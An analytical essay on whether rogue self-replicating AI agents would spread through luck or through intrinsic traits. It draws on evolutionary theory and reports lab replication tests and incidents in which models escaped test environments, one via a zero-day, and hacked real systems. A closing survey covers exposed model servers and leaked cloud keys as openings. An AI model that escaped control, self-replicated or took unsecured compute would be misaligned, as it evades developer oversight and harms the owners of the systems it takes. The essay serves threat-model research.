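# Luck and intrinsic traits in the spread of rogue AI agents

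## What it means for a rogue AI agent to spread by luck

A rogue AI agent is one that runs without the permission or control of any developer or operator. If such agents copied themselves between computers, they would form a population in which some left many more copies than others. Biologists distinguish two explanations for the same pattern in plants and animals. The successful organisms may have been better suited to surviving and reproducing, or they may have happened to be in the right place. The distinction matters for software too, because natural selection can make a population better at reproducing only if success depends on its members' traits.

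Suppose two agents have identical weights, the numbers that determine how a language model responds, and run the same software with the same initial instructions. One starts beside an unsecured server full of GPUs, the chips usually used to run large models, and has a hundred copies after a month. The other starts on a locked network and has none. If they had swapped starting places, their results would have been reversed. Selection cannot explain the gap because it requires a difference between the agents, and these two are identical.

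Someone who arrived after the month was over could easily miss this. The lucky agent might keep its working notes in French and the other in English, with the language having no effect on copying. Every copy would inherit the habit, so a survey would find 101 agents writing in French and one in English, and the surveyor might wrongly infer that French helped agents spread. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes a case of this form, called "Accident", in which a trait plays no causal part in reproduction but spreads because its bearers happen to have more offspring, which inherit it.

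### What a copy needs

Besides the model's weights, a working agent needs agent software, which passes information to the model and carries out the actions it chooses, and a prompt, which contains the written instructions and notes the model works from. It also needs hardware with enough memory to run all of this. RepliBench, a 2025 test suite by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, measures the abilities an AI agent needs to copy itself. It divides the job into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of wherever they are stored, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for long periods.

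Some of these demands are easier to meet than they seem. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out that an agent doesn't have to bring its weights with it if a public website offers them for download. They also argue that a small model could spread over cheap household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes, though slowly, with the population taking days to double. The number of openings therefore depends partly on how much hardware the agent needs. An opening is a place where a copy could run without permission, such as an unsecured server, an account reached with leaked credentials, or a provider that does few checks.

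### Selection, drift and the parameter S

An agent's reproductive success is the number of working copies it produces over a stated period. The definition has to include the period because a count of offspring per individual misses differences in speed. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper describes two hypothetical types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, one faster because its metabolism is more efficient. Every individual of either type has exactly two offspring. But if the fast type splits daily and the slow type every second day, then after ten days a single founder of the fast type has become 1,024 individuals and a founder of the slow type 32.

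A type is a group of AI agents that share the same intrinsic properties, such as the same weights and agent software. A lineage is one agent and all the copies descended from it. Selection is change in a population's make-up that occurs because some types reproduce more due to their intrinsic properties. Drift is change caused by accidents of reproduction rather than by differences between types.

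*Explaining Drift from a Deterministic Setting* (Bourrat 2016) sets out a common statistical way to distinguish selection from drift before looking for a physical account. Each type has an expected number of offspring. Selection is the effect of differences in those expected numbers, and drift is the effect of random departures from them. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is not enough, because a result can match the expected value and still be an accident. Suppose agents of some type leave ten copies on average, and one of them leaves exactly ten, but only because an administrator carelessly opened a server to it just as its own methods were failing. The result matches the average, but the agent's characteristics did not produce it. Godfrey-Smith instead requires that variation in the characteristics of a population's members cause their different rates of reproduction, and that offspring inherit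 the variation.

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith made this requirement into a scale, S, which measures how far differences in reproductive success depend on differences in intrinsic properties. Intrinsic properties are those that do not depend on the existence or arrangement of other things. An agent's weights are intrinsic, while the network it runs on is extrinsic. Burian (2010), in a review of the book, illustrates the contrast with a pair of twins. Lightning kills one before it can reproduce, and the other has many offspring. The twins' intrinsic properties do not explain this difference, as they would if S were high.

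Low S does not require freak events like lightning. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of the book of the same name, the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses a more ordinary example, the cells of an animal's body. Cells in the line that produces eggs and sperm can have descendants in later generations, while the body's other cells cannot, because of where they are located. The first agent in the example above owed its hundred copies to its location in much the same way.

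Godfrey-Smith's framework has other parameters, including the fidelity of heredity (H), the abundance of variation (V), the strength of reproductive competition (α) and how smoothly success changes with small changes in character (C). Three more describe how reproduction is organised: bottlenecks (B), reproductive specialisation (G) and integration (I). H is high when an AI agent spreads by copying its weights, because the copied file is normally exact. In Burian's summary, a population with high H but low S and C undergoes extreme drift, because circumstances determine which members survive and the survivors pass on whatever traits they happened to have.

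S is a matter of degree, and Burian reports that Godfrey-Smith regards the usual picture of drift and selection as opposed forces as a mistake. To see how drift and selection can mix, suppose the number of copies an agent leaves equals the number of openings it meets times the share it uses. Type A uses half of its openings and type B a quarter. An A agent that meets four openings leaves two copies, while a B agent that meets forty leaves ten. The B agent is less capable but leaves more copies because of where it was. If both types meet equally many openings on average, A agents will leave twice as many copies on average, and that difference is due to what they are. Bourrat thinks the account is on the right track and proposes corrections to it, but the outline is enough to state the dispute.

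### The luck thesis and the trait thesis

According to the luck thesis, openings are rare and scattered, and agents find them by accident. Its best model is an example Bourrat uses, in which dandelion seeds blow over bare rock. There are two types of seed, equally numerous and equally able to grow, and only two patches of soil, each with room for one plant. Half of the time, one type takes both patches and the other disappears, even if there are millions of seeds. With ten patches, the chance that one type takes them all drops to 1 in 512, so the outcome is so erratic because soil is scarce.

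A defender of the luck thesis can grant that copying takes a great deal of skill, because S concerns differences between agents and a skill they all share creates none. If most rogue agents ran on the same few capable models, they might all be able to exploit an unsecured server, and their lineages would then differ only in which ones started near one. An opening can also arise without any effort by the agent, as in a July 2026 case in which Anthropic's models compromised real systems during a test that was supposed to be a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and that the models treated what they found there as part of the exercise.

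According to the trait thesis, an agent can affect which openings it meets, unlike a twin struck by lightning, because it can search for openings, choose among them and try again after a failure. On this view, the number of openings an agent meets results from its abilities, and so does whether a network counts as locked. An incident at OpenAI in the same month supports this view. As *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) recounts, OpenAI was testing its models on finding and exploiting software flaws, and had relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet. The models got out by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet exists. A weaker agent would presumably have stayed inside.

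Laboratory results also partly support the trait thesis. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or fewer could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 (an open-weight model) and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. What an agent passes to its successors also matters. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the same experiments, passing debugging notes from one generation to the next raised the success rate for getting a model running from 45% to as much as 84%.

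These differences between agents are real, but they mostly affect the share of openings an agent can use. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the test network contained machines an agent could take over and that the researchers had removed some security steps. The test therefore does not show how often an agent would encounter such machines on the open internet, or whether better agents would encounter more of them. The two July incidents do not show this either, because each involved one developer's models in one setting, and estimating S requires data on different agents in comparable settings.

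The disagreement therefore depends on whether skill at searching can overcome a bad start. If a capable agent on a poor network regularly reaches a good one, starting places will matter less over time, and S will be high. If it usually gets stuck, the agents that began in good places will fill the population, whatever their abilities.

### Rogue replication as of late 2026

Researchers were measuring the relevant abilities well before any model had all of them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability of agents to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. The researchers built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks related to this ability. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that this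 gave no assurance about the next generation of models. METR returned to the subject in a 2024 post, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In 2026 it examined "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, which 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses. One motive considered there is getting more computing power, which models may seek because training rewards them for pursuing a solution by whatever means they can find. In the terms used here, an agent inside an AI company would have an exceptionally good starting place.

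By October 2026 agents had copied models from machine to machine in laboratories, and had broken out of test environments and into other people's systems, but there was no public record of a lasting escape. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model to all eight machines of an isolated network in four runs out of five. Import AI (2026) describes a separate laboratory worm that completed its full sequence about 37% of the time, with some ready-made tools to help it replicate. Outside the laboratory, *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's escaped models hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers traced OpenAI agents to at least 12 more websites. Furze argues that none of the incidents known by early September was a true rogue AI, and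 under the strict definition given above the July cases do look more like break-outs, since a developer had launched the models for a test. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the term "rogue" more freely, but on 9 October he too classed full escape as hypothetical. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an outside expert commenting on an earlier copying experiment, from May, knew of no case in which anyone had done the same outside a laboratory with a locally run language model.

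No established rogue population is on record, so investigators cannot yet compare the two theses by counting descendants in the wild. They can, however, prepare the comparison and try it on similar cases. They first need to sort an agent's properties into intrinsic traits and circumstances, which is harder than the example of weights and networks suggests. They also need to survey how unevenly opportunities to spread are distributed, and to find a measure of success that holds across models, targets and repeated runs. They can then calculate when the luck of individual agents would decide which lineage takes over, and check the method against computer worms and the Hugging Face incident. The decisive test is to swap the agents' starting places and run the spread again. Even a clear result would support only narrow conclusions, particularly in the dispute between Dan Hendrycks and the philosophers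 Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich over whether selection would make AI systems selfish.

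## Deciding which properties of an AI agent are intrinsic

Estimating S for a group of rogue agents first requires dividing each agent's properties into those that belong to the agent and those that belong to its situation. Weights and networks are easy to classify. A password the agent recently copied into its notes is harder, and philosophers of biology have argued for decades about similar cases in animals.

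### Godfrey-Smith's test

Godfrey-Smith separates selection from drift with a counterfactual test. As Bourrat explains it, selection is at work if the individuals would have had different reproductive success had they themselves been different, whatever their circumstances. Drift is at work if different circumstances would have changed their extrinsic properties, and this in turn would have changed how many offspring they had.

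These questions are useful for explaining the gap between two agents, but not for explaining a single agent's result, because the answer to both is then nearly always yes. An agent with scrambled weights or a server without power would have left no copies. Suppose agent A leaves a hundred copies and agent B leaves ten. If B would have left a hundred with A's weights on B's own server, the weights explain the gap. If B would have left a hundred with its own weights on A's server, the server explains it. Both matter if, for instance, either change alone would have raised B's total to forty.

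The condition "whatever their circumstances" is hard to meet because an agent's success can depend on the hardware available. Suppose A runs a large, capable model and B a small one. A leaves more copies on servers full of GPUs, but only B can run on cheap household devices, where it spreads slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "ecological fitness" as a correspondence between an organism's traits and its environment, like that between a square peg and a square hole. Anyone who claims that a difference in weights caused a difference in success therefore has to say which environments the claim covers.

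An intrinsic difference can also accompany success without causing it. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* calls this a correlated response. Suppose the training that made a model good at fixing software errors also made it write its notes in French. The model's descendants would spread because they fix errors well, and the French notes would spread with them. Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement therefore has to apply to each trait separately. An intrinsic property is only a candidate explanation until investigators show that changing it alone changes how many copies an agent leaves.

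### When small differences have large effects

Godfrey-Smith's parameter C, for continuity, is high when similar agents leave similar numbers of copies, so that an agent slightly better at debugging leaves slightly more. It is low when nearly identical agents can leave very different numbers, for example because one wrong character in a configuration file stops an otherwise excellent agent from starting. Biologists often picture this as a landscape in which similar organisms are near one another and height represents success. The landscape is smooth when C is high and becomes more jagged as C falls.

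Low C and low S together give the clearest cases of drift, but Godfrey-Smith thinks that a population in which only C is low, where "tiny internal accidents lead to reproductive consequences", might also look like drift. If trivial differences decide which agents succeed, there is no particular reason to expect a successful agent's slightly altered descendants to succeed too, so the population does not improve step by step.

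Bourrat objects that C combines two kinds of small difference. One is a difference in circumstances, such as landing on a locked machine instead of the open one beside it. When such differences have large effects, he says Ce ("e" for extrinsic) is low, and he thinks this only magnifies the effect of circumstances that S already measures. The other is a difference in the agent itself, such as the error in the configuration file. When these have large effects, Ci ("i" for intrinsic) is low, and by Godfrey-Smith's own rule about S the resulting change should count as selection. Bourrat (2015), in *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection*, adds that Godfrey-Smith gives no principled threshold for a "small" difference or a "large" effect, so nothing marks the point at which an intrinsic difference would count as drift rather than selection.

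Bourrat seems right about the cause. An agent that fails because of an error in its own files fails because of an intrinsic property, and copies that inherit the error will fail too. But Godfrey-Smith's association of low C with drift is still somewhat useful for prediction. Bourrat himself holds that when Ci is low, selection has no steady direction and is very unlikely to produce anything as complex as an eye with a lens, and he concedes that observers would find it extremely hard to tell this from drift. Low Ci would therefore reassure someone worried that rogue agents would gradually get better at spreading, much as low S would. The reasons differ, though, so it makes sense to estimate the two separately. It isn't obvious what Ci would be for AI agents. Software is often brittle, but a language model can read an error message and repair the fault, which would make small defects matter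 less.

### Traits that circumstances produce

Bourrat's more general objection concerns intrinsic properties that an individual acquires by accident. In one case, lightning burns one animal and misses another, and only the unburnt one reproduces. Being burnt is a property of the animal's own body, so Godfrey-Smith's definition, read literally, makes this an intrinsic difference and therefore a case of selection, although philosophers treat death by lightning as a standard example of drift. Bourrat contrasts this with a case in which the two animals carry different versions of a gene, one of which predisposes its bearers to escape bushfires. Again only one animal is burnt, but this time the difference reflects selection, even though an observer who looked only at the burns could not tell the two cases apart.

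In his other example, two animals are equally susceptible to a disease, but only one catches it. That animal uses up fat fighting the disease and has a different number of offspring as a result. The amount of body fat it has is an intrinsic property, but the animal is thin because of a chance infection.

Godfrey-Smith's distinction goes wrong in these cases because it is based only on what individuals are like at one moment, regardless of how they came to be that way. Bourrat proposes that a property should count towards selection only if it is both intrinsic and insensitive to differences in circumstances. His examples of these "intrinsic-invariable" properties are having a particular gene and having two legs. Burns and fat reserves are "intrinsic-variable", and differences in them count towards drift unless they result from an intrinsic-invariable difference, as the burns do in the bushfire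 case.

AI agents could easily acquire properties by accident. Suppose two identical agents start on different machines, and on the first day one of them finds a password for a large cloud account and saves it. A week later it uses the password to start a hundred copies, while the other agent has started none. Godfrey-Smith's definition suggests drift if applied on the first morning, when the agents are still identical, but selection if applied on the seventh day, when their memories differ. Bourrat's version gives drift on both dates, which is the sensible answer. Either agent would have saved the password if it had been on that machine, so the difference in memory comes from circumstances.

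The remedy requires investigators to know an agent's history. Two agents might hold the same password, one because it stumbled on it and the other because it had a skill its rivals lacked. Their memories could look identical to someone who seized both, but only the second agent's advantage would count towards selection. Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace causes. A model's weights depend on the data and computers its developer happened to have, so over a long enough history even the weights are products of circumstance. Bourrat accepts this, and says that a property is invariable only over a stated period and range of environments. His example in the thesis is human height, which differs between morning and evening because gravity acts on the body during the day, but can count as fixed over a shorter time. For rogue agents, the natural start of the period is the moment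 an agent escapes its developer's control.

One worry about the proposal is that only genes would qualify as intrinsic, which for agents would mean only the weights. Bourrat replies that parents also pass on other fairly invariable things, such as mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Agent software could qualify in the same way. He also answers the worry that "invariable" might just be another way of saying "heritable". AI agents separate the two more clearly than most animals do. An animal's offspring do not inherit its burns, but an agent's copies can inherit a password saved in its memory, so the effects of luck can pass down a lineage.

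The most important worry for agents is about traits that evolved to change during life, such as the sex of some fish. Bourrat replies that the pattern of change can be invariable even when the trait is not. The same reply helps with an agent's memory, such as the debugging notes in Zhou and Freeman's tests. The contents of these notes depend partly on which errors earlier copies happened to encounter. The tendency to write useful notes and read them before starting work can come from the weights and the agent software, and may count as a trait even though the notes themselves do not.

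### Sorting the properties of an agent

The table below applies both versions of the distinction to eight properties. It assumes a period of one month after the escape and a range of machines that can all run the agent without modification. It also treats the agent as the software and data that a copy can receive, so the machine running the agent is part of its surroundings.

| Property | Intrinsic on Godfrey-Smith's definition? | Insensitive to circumstances, as Bourrat requires? | What a difference counts towards |
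|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, unless the agent retrains them | Selection |
| Agent software | Yes | Usually, though some agents could rewrite it | Selection, if it stays the same |
| Prompt | Yes | The starting instructions are, but later additions may not be | Disputed |
| Accumulated memory | Yes | No, because it records what the agent has met | Disputed; drift if chance events produced it |
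| Stolen credential held in memory | The characters are, but their power to open an account is not | No | Disputed; drift unless a difference in skill obtained it |
| Money | No, because it depends on other people's records | No | Drift, unless a difference in skill earned it |
| Hardware | No | No | Drift, unless a difference in skill secured it |
| Network location | No | No | Drift, unless a difference in skill led the agent there |

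Whether the credential is intrinsic is disputed partly because the word covers both a password and the access it gives. The password sits in the agent's memory, but it is useful only while some server accepts it, so an administrator can remove the advantage by changing the password, without touching the agent. Similarly, an agent may hold the secret key to a digital wallet, but the balance depends on a ledger that other computers maintain. Much of the advantage in both cases is therefore extrinsic even on Godfrey-Smith's simpler definition. Debugging notes are a harder case for that definition, because a good note about a common error stays useful on many machines and no outsider can cancel it.

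Whether a prompt is intrinsic is disputed because agent software differs. If every copy receives the same fixed prompt, it behaves like a gene and belongs with the weights. Some software lets an agent add to its own prompt, and those additions belong with memory. It is sensible to treat the prompt's wording at the moment of escape as a trait and later additions as a record of events.

The table's classifications depend on the timescale and the range of environments assumed. Over an hour, an agent's memory might hardly change, and investigators could reasonably treat it as fixed. Over several years, agents might retrain their own weights on data they had found, and the weights would no longer be invariable. An agent that reached a small machine might also have to compress its weights to fit, storing each number less precisely, and the compressed model might work less well. The weights are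 then a stable trait among large machines, but across large and small ones they partly reflect where the agent has been. Whether the compressed model is still "the same model" depends on how finely one describes it. Bourrat admits that his account has this problem, since an individual may stay red while changing from scarlet to crimson, and he knows of no satisfactory solution.

Leaving memory out of the definition of a type keeps each type large enough to study. If every intrinsic property counted, two agents with the same weights would become different types as soon as they saved different notes. Each type would soon have only one member, and nobody could compare how well types do on average. Defining a type by its weights, agent software and starting prompt avoids this problem and agrees with Bourrat's rule over periods of days or weeks.

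### An agent that finds openings because it searches well

The trait thesis relies on the exception in the last two rows of the table. Being next to an unsecured server is an extrinsic property, but an agent may be there because it is good at finding such servers. In *Two kinds of drift?*, Jeler discusses an equivalent case in animals, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which some individuals live more often in good patches of habitat because they prefer them. Jeler agrees with Brandon that this is selection for a tendency to choose habitats, and reserves the term "circumstantial trait" for extrinsic properties that intrinsic ones do not cause, such as a snail being where a cow happens to step, for reasons unrelated to the snail's colour.

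John Beatty's work gives a way to apply this to searching. In 1984 he described drift as "indiscriminate sampling" and selection as "discriminate sampling". The parents of each generation are a sample of the individuals that might have reproduced. Sampling is indiscriminate when physical differences between the individuals do not affect which of them are sampled. Jeler illustrates the contrast with a textbook example in which fifty of a hundred pack horses fall to their deaths from a mountain path. The sampling was discriminate if the survivors were more sure-footed for genetic reasons, and indiscriminate if rocks fell at unpredictable moments and no horse could have avoided them.

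A search can involve both kinds of sampling. Suppose one machine in a thousand has an opening that any agent could use. In a month, each agent of type A checks 2,000 machines and each agent of type B checks 500, because type A's model wastes less time on dead ends. If the openings are scattered at random, A agents find an average of two each and B agents find 0.5, a fourfold difference that comes from skill. But about one A agent in seven will find nothing, and about one in seven will find four or more. Since the A agents are identical, these differences come from which machines they happened to check.

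In this example, a randomly chosen B agent will find more openings than a randomly chosen A agent about 8% of the time. Beatty used a similar case to argue that it is difficult to distinguish the improbable results of selection from drift. Dark and light moths live in a wood with both dark and light trees, and birds eat the moths that stand out. Dark moths should do better if most of the trees are dark. But one year they might happen to land mostly on light trees, and the birds would then eat more of them than expected. The birds would be choosing by colour, so the sampling would be discriminate, yet the dark moths would decline because of where they landed. *Beatty on Chance and Natural Selection*, a reply to his paper, argues that the example shows at most that the effects of selection and drift are sometimes difficult to separate.

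For searching agents the reply seems correct, because the effects of speed and luck can be described separately even when one offsets the other. A's greater speed raises its expected number of openings, and luck moves the actual number above or below that. With equal numbers of both types, the difference between types accounts for about 31% of the variance in openings found after one month. This share is a rough stand-in for S, since a good estimate of S would also need data on copies. If each agent kept searching at its own constant speed for ten months, the share would rise to about 82%, because good and bad luck tend to even out over a long search. The share depends on the length of the search even when the agents' skill stays the same, so an estimate of S has to include the period it covers.

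Jeler similarly thinks that a population can undergo selection and drift at once. Beatty's definitions seem to rule this out by requiring that physical differences play no part in reproductive success under drift, a mistake Jeler attributes to defining drift by what is absent. If the horses that escape the rocks must then swim a dangerous river, and one type swims better, differences in swimming ability and exposure to rocks both affect how many offspring the horses leave. Likewise, an agent's speed and the contents of the machines it checks separately affect how many openings it finds.

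Comparing the averages of two types can mislead, however, if the types start in different places. Bourrat imagines two equally fit types of plant, one of which happens to grow nearer a river, where there is more good soil, so its seeds do better year after year. This advantage is predictable, so it is not random in the usual sense, but it is not selection either, because the plants' own traits did not put them by the river. Bourrat suggests calling it "broad-sense drift" to distinguish it from the random kind. The same could easily happen with rogue agents. A developer may run most of its models in its own data centres or with a favoured cloud provider, so escaped agents of one type might begin with good access to computing power and those of another with little. A large, steady difference between types would then look like a difference in skill at finding computing power. Counting more agents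 would not remove the error, since all agents of one type would share the same advantage.

A skill can itself have an accidental source. Suppose one agent searches efficiently because of its weights, and another because the first machine it reached contained unusually helpful notes. On Bourrat's rule, only the first agent's skill is a trait. The second agent's skill comes from the machine it happened to reach first, even though its later finds depend on using what it learned there.

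Jeler rejects both Godfrey-Smith's and Bourrat's distinctions because of rarity, a different kind of extrinsic property. In some species, an individual does better because few others share its colour pattern. Its rarity depends on the rest of the population and is therefore extrinsic, yet biologists regard the process as selection. A rogue agent of an unusual type might similarly survive because security software recognised only the common types. Jeler therefore excludes from his circumstantial traits any property that rests on a comparison between individuals' intrinsic properties, as rarity does. This correction seems worthwhile, because the unusual agent's advantage still depends on what it is like compared with others. The agent would lose that advantage if its type became common.

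### Two identical agents with unequal success

Philosophers have argued about cases with no intrinsic difference using the example of identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning. Sober (2019), in *Fitness and the Twins*, traces the example to Michael Scriven, whose 1959 version used a bomb or a falling tree instead of lightning. The usual lesson is that fitness cannot be an individual's number of offspring, because the twins were equally fit but had different numbers of offspring.

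On the propensity account, fitness is a tendency to leave offspring, comparable to the fragility of a glass that may never break. Pence and Ramsey give Brandon's formula for it:

A(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ

Here A(O, E) is the fitness of organism O in environment E, each Qᵢ is a possible number of offspring, and P(Qᵢ) is the probability of that number. An agent with a 90% chance of leaving no copies, a 9% chance of leaving ten and a 1% chance of leaving a hundred has a fitness of 0 + 0.9 + 1, or 1.9. Two identical agents in the same environment have the same fitness even if, by chance, one leaves a hundred copies and the other none.

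Bourrat objects that this account leaves the source of the probabilities unclear, especially if the world is deterministic, meaning that the same starting conditions always lead to the same result. He prefers to explain the probabilities by small differences in the surroundings. In his thesis, he also considers identical organisms that begin in identical conditions but choose truly at random where to look for food. Some would find more than others, although nothing inside or outside them differed at the start. Bourrat calls this "probabilistic drift", and Jeler uses the same name for drift that arises when a heritable trait affects reproduction in an inherently random way.

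This matters in practice for language models because they usually choose each word partly at random. Two identical agents on identical machines could therefore try different approaches to the same problem, and only one approach might work. Computers normally generate random numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value called a seed, so the difference may trace back to the seeds. If the machine supplied the seeds, for instance from its clock, Bourrat would presumably treat the difference as another accident of circumstance. If the choices were truly random, the difference would be probabilistic drift. Either way, neither agent is better than the other at spreading.

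Sober thinks the argument about the twins begins from a mistaken assumption. In his view, evolutionary theory concerns the fitness of traits and doesn't commit biologists to saying whether the twins are equally fit. An individual lives only once, so estimating its fitness is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. But many individuals share a trait. If someone tosses each of a thousand coins once, the proportion of heads will usually fall within about three percentage points of the coins' average bias, even if the coins are not all alike. By the same reasoning, one agent with a hundred copies reveals little, while the average over a thousand agents with the same weights could reveal a good deal about the environments in which they ran.

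Sober also doubts that talking about luck helps much. If the twin who died was unlucky, the survivor was lucky that the lightning missed her, and everyone who has lived to have children has been lucky in a similar way. If biologists excluded every life affected by luck, they would have no data left. This is a good reason not to remove lucky agents from a sample one by one. It does not rule out comparing whole groups whose members had similar opportunities, which is how biologists usually estimate the fitness of a trait. Sober accepts that researchers could in principle estimate one organism's fitness by cloning it many times and raising the clones in identical environments. This is rarely possible with animals but much easier with software.

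The statistical account focuses even less on the individual. Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew argued in 2002 that selection and drift are not causes that act on organisms. Births and deaths have causes, such as predators and storms, while "selection" and "drift" describe the expected and unexpected parts of the change in a population's totals. On this view, whether drift occurred is a question about the population, and there is nothing more to explain about two identical agents once someone has described what happened to each of them, such as that only one had an open server nearby.

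This account fits the evidence investigators would see first, which is the number of copies of each type. But Bourrat's objection to all purely statistical definitions of drift applies here, because different causes can produce the same numbers. Investigators could not tell from counts alone whether a type spread because it searches well or because it began in a good data centre. They would need to know this to forecast its spread, since a type that searches well might keep its advantage on new networks, while one that only had a good start would lose it as soon as its agents had to start somewhere else.

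Brandon, who introduced the formula above, argues that individual fitnesses are real and treats selection and drift as parts of a single sampling process. His solution (Brandon 2005) depends on solving the biological version of the reference-class problem, which is how to decide which group to use when assigning a probability to one case. An agent's chance of finding an opening may be one in a thousand among all machines and one in ten on a badly run university network, and both figures can be correct. Sober raises the same difficulty about the twins, who lived in the same wood although only one stood where the lightning struck. He says there is no uniquely correct answer to whether they lived in the same environment.

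Whether two identical agents spread differently by chance or because their prospects differed depends on how large an area counts as their environment. If it is the whole internet, both agents had the same environment and the same fitness, so only chance separated them. If it is the network on which each agent started, their environments and prospects differed, although neither agent was better. Investigators need to set this boundary before they count any copies, because someone who already knew the result could redraw it to attribute the same gap to either chance or unequal prospects.

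## Estimating how unevenly usable servers and credentials are spread

The luck thesis assumes that usable servers and credentials are like the patches of soil in Bourrat's dandelion example, which are so few that accident decides which seeds reach them. If they were instead spread evenly across the internet, an agent's starting network would hardly matter, and neither would the boundary investigators drew around its environment. Recent surveys of exposed servers and leaked keys let us check part of this assumption.

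### Why scarce patches produce drift

Bourrat's example has two patches of soil and two equally able types of seed, which gives four equally likely results. Type A takes both patches in one result, type B takes both in another, and each type takes one patch in the other two, so one type disappears half the time.

More seeds would not change this, because they would land on rock or compete for the same two patches. If there are K patches and type A takes each with probability p, A's share of the next generation has a standard deviation, or typical error, of √(p(1 − p)/K). For two equally common types, the typical error is 35 percentage points with two patches, 5 with a hundred and 0.5 with ten thousand.

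In Bourrat's physical explanation, drift vanishes when every individual of one type has a counterpart of the other type in the same kind of spot. Counterparts can be missing because the whole population is small, one type is much rarer than the other, or good spots are rare. Only the last condition applies to the dandelions, but all three could apply to rogue agents. The first escaped agents would probably be few, a new type might begin as a single agent, and good servers may be scarce.

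For an AI agent, a fertile patch is an opening with enough GPU memory and disk space to run a copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade, 2026) tested whether models could break into servers and copy themselves there. The largest open-weight model tested needed about 119 GB of disk space and two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while a model with 27 billion parameters ran on one such GPU. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, so an opening that lasts a day is long enough to produce one, though the copy would soon have to move or stop.

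An opening can also hold more than one copy, unlike Bourrat's patches. Besides the number of openings, it therefore matters how many have enough memory, how long they last and how many agents could share one.

### Exposed model servers

Researchers have measured exposed model servers better than any other kind of opening. Many of these servers run Ollama, a free program that runs language models on the user's own hardware and has no built-in login. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses where an Ollama server answered requests from strangers. Only 16,059 of them answered on the last day. Ollama is only one such program. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counts 320,102 public-facing services across 15 programs, but some may require a password, so that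 total is not a count of openings.

An agent searching on a given day would mostly find long-lived servers, even though most addresses were visible only briefly. The median address was visible on five days, 26.4% appeared on only one, and about 6% of the population changed every day. But these lifetimes count each address once, however long it lasted, so they understate the share of long-lived servers open on a given day. Xu and colleagues recorded about 4.8 million daily sightings. They saw 6,619 addresses on 180 days or more, and about 9,050 others on at least 90 days. Even at the minimum for each group, these addresses account for about 2 million sightings. They therefore made up about 10% of the year's list but at least 42% of the servers open on an average day.

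*Silent Brothers*, a joint project of the security vendor SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found a similar pattern among 175,108 Ollama hosts detected over 293 days of scans. The 13% of hosts that appeared in more than 100 observations accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The paper also identified about 5,000 hosts that were both highly capable and online 87% of the time on average. An agent that found one of these would have a much better base than one that found a typical host.

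Neither survey measured GPU memory, but the sizes of the models on the servers are indirect evidence of it. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often has only 135 million parameters and takes up 271 MB. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 servers a day. SentinelLABS found that models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, present on 26% of hosts, and that smaller sizes were nearly as common. Most models were in a compressed format that stores each parameter in four bits. A 14-billion-parameter model in that format takes about 7 GB, so most of these machines may have far less memory than the GPUs in the Palisade experiment. However, someone with a powerful GPU can choose to run a small model.

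Several agents can share a server by sending requests to the same loaded model, though each will wait longer for answers. They would then run on whatever model the owner had installed. An agent reproduces its own type only if the server already has its model or the agent can install it there. Xu and colleagues note that an exposed server may give strangers control over its models as well as its computing power.

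Agents would also have human competitors. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy servers for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Each decoy averaged about 870 interactions a day, although a few very active addresses accounted for much of this. Most visitors were automated programs that identified the server and listed its models, but some tried to install cryptocurrency miners or exhaust the server's resources. A rogue agent might therefore find that criminals are already using an open server's GPU.

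### Leaked cloud keys

A key to a cloud account can be more useful than an exposed server, because its holder may be able to rent many machines at the owner's expense. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* also finds that stolen or misused identities underpinned 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025.

The number of leaked keys depends heavily on whether researchers test them. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched 10 million websites and found about 2 million strings that looked like keys to 14 services, but only 1,748 worked. Almost all the false matches were harmless text resembling GitHub tokens, so the results for separate services are more informative. About 19% of the apparent keys to the cloud services AWS and Azure worked (283 for AWS and 73 for Azure). Including 29 for Alibaba's cloud, the researchers found 385 working keys to services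 that rent out computers. The true number is larger, because they looked only at websites' landing pages and did not cover every cloud company.

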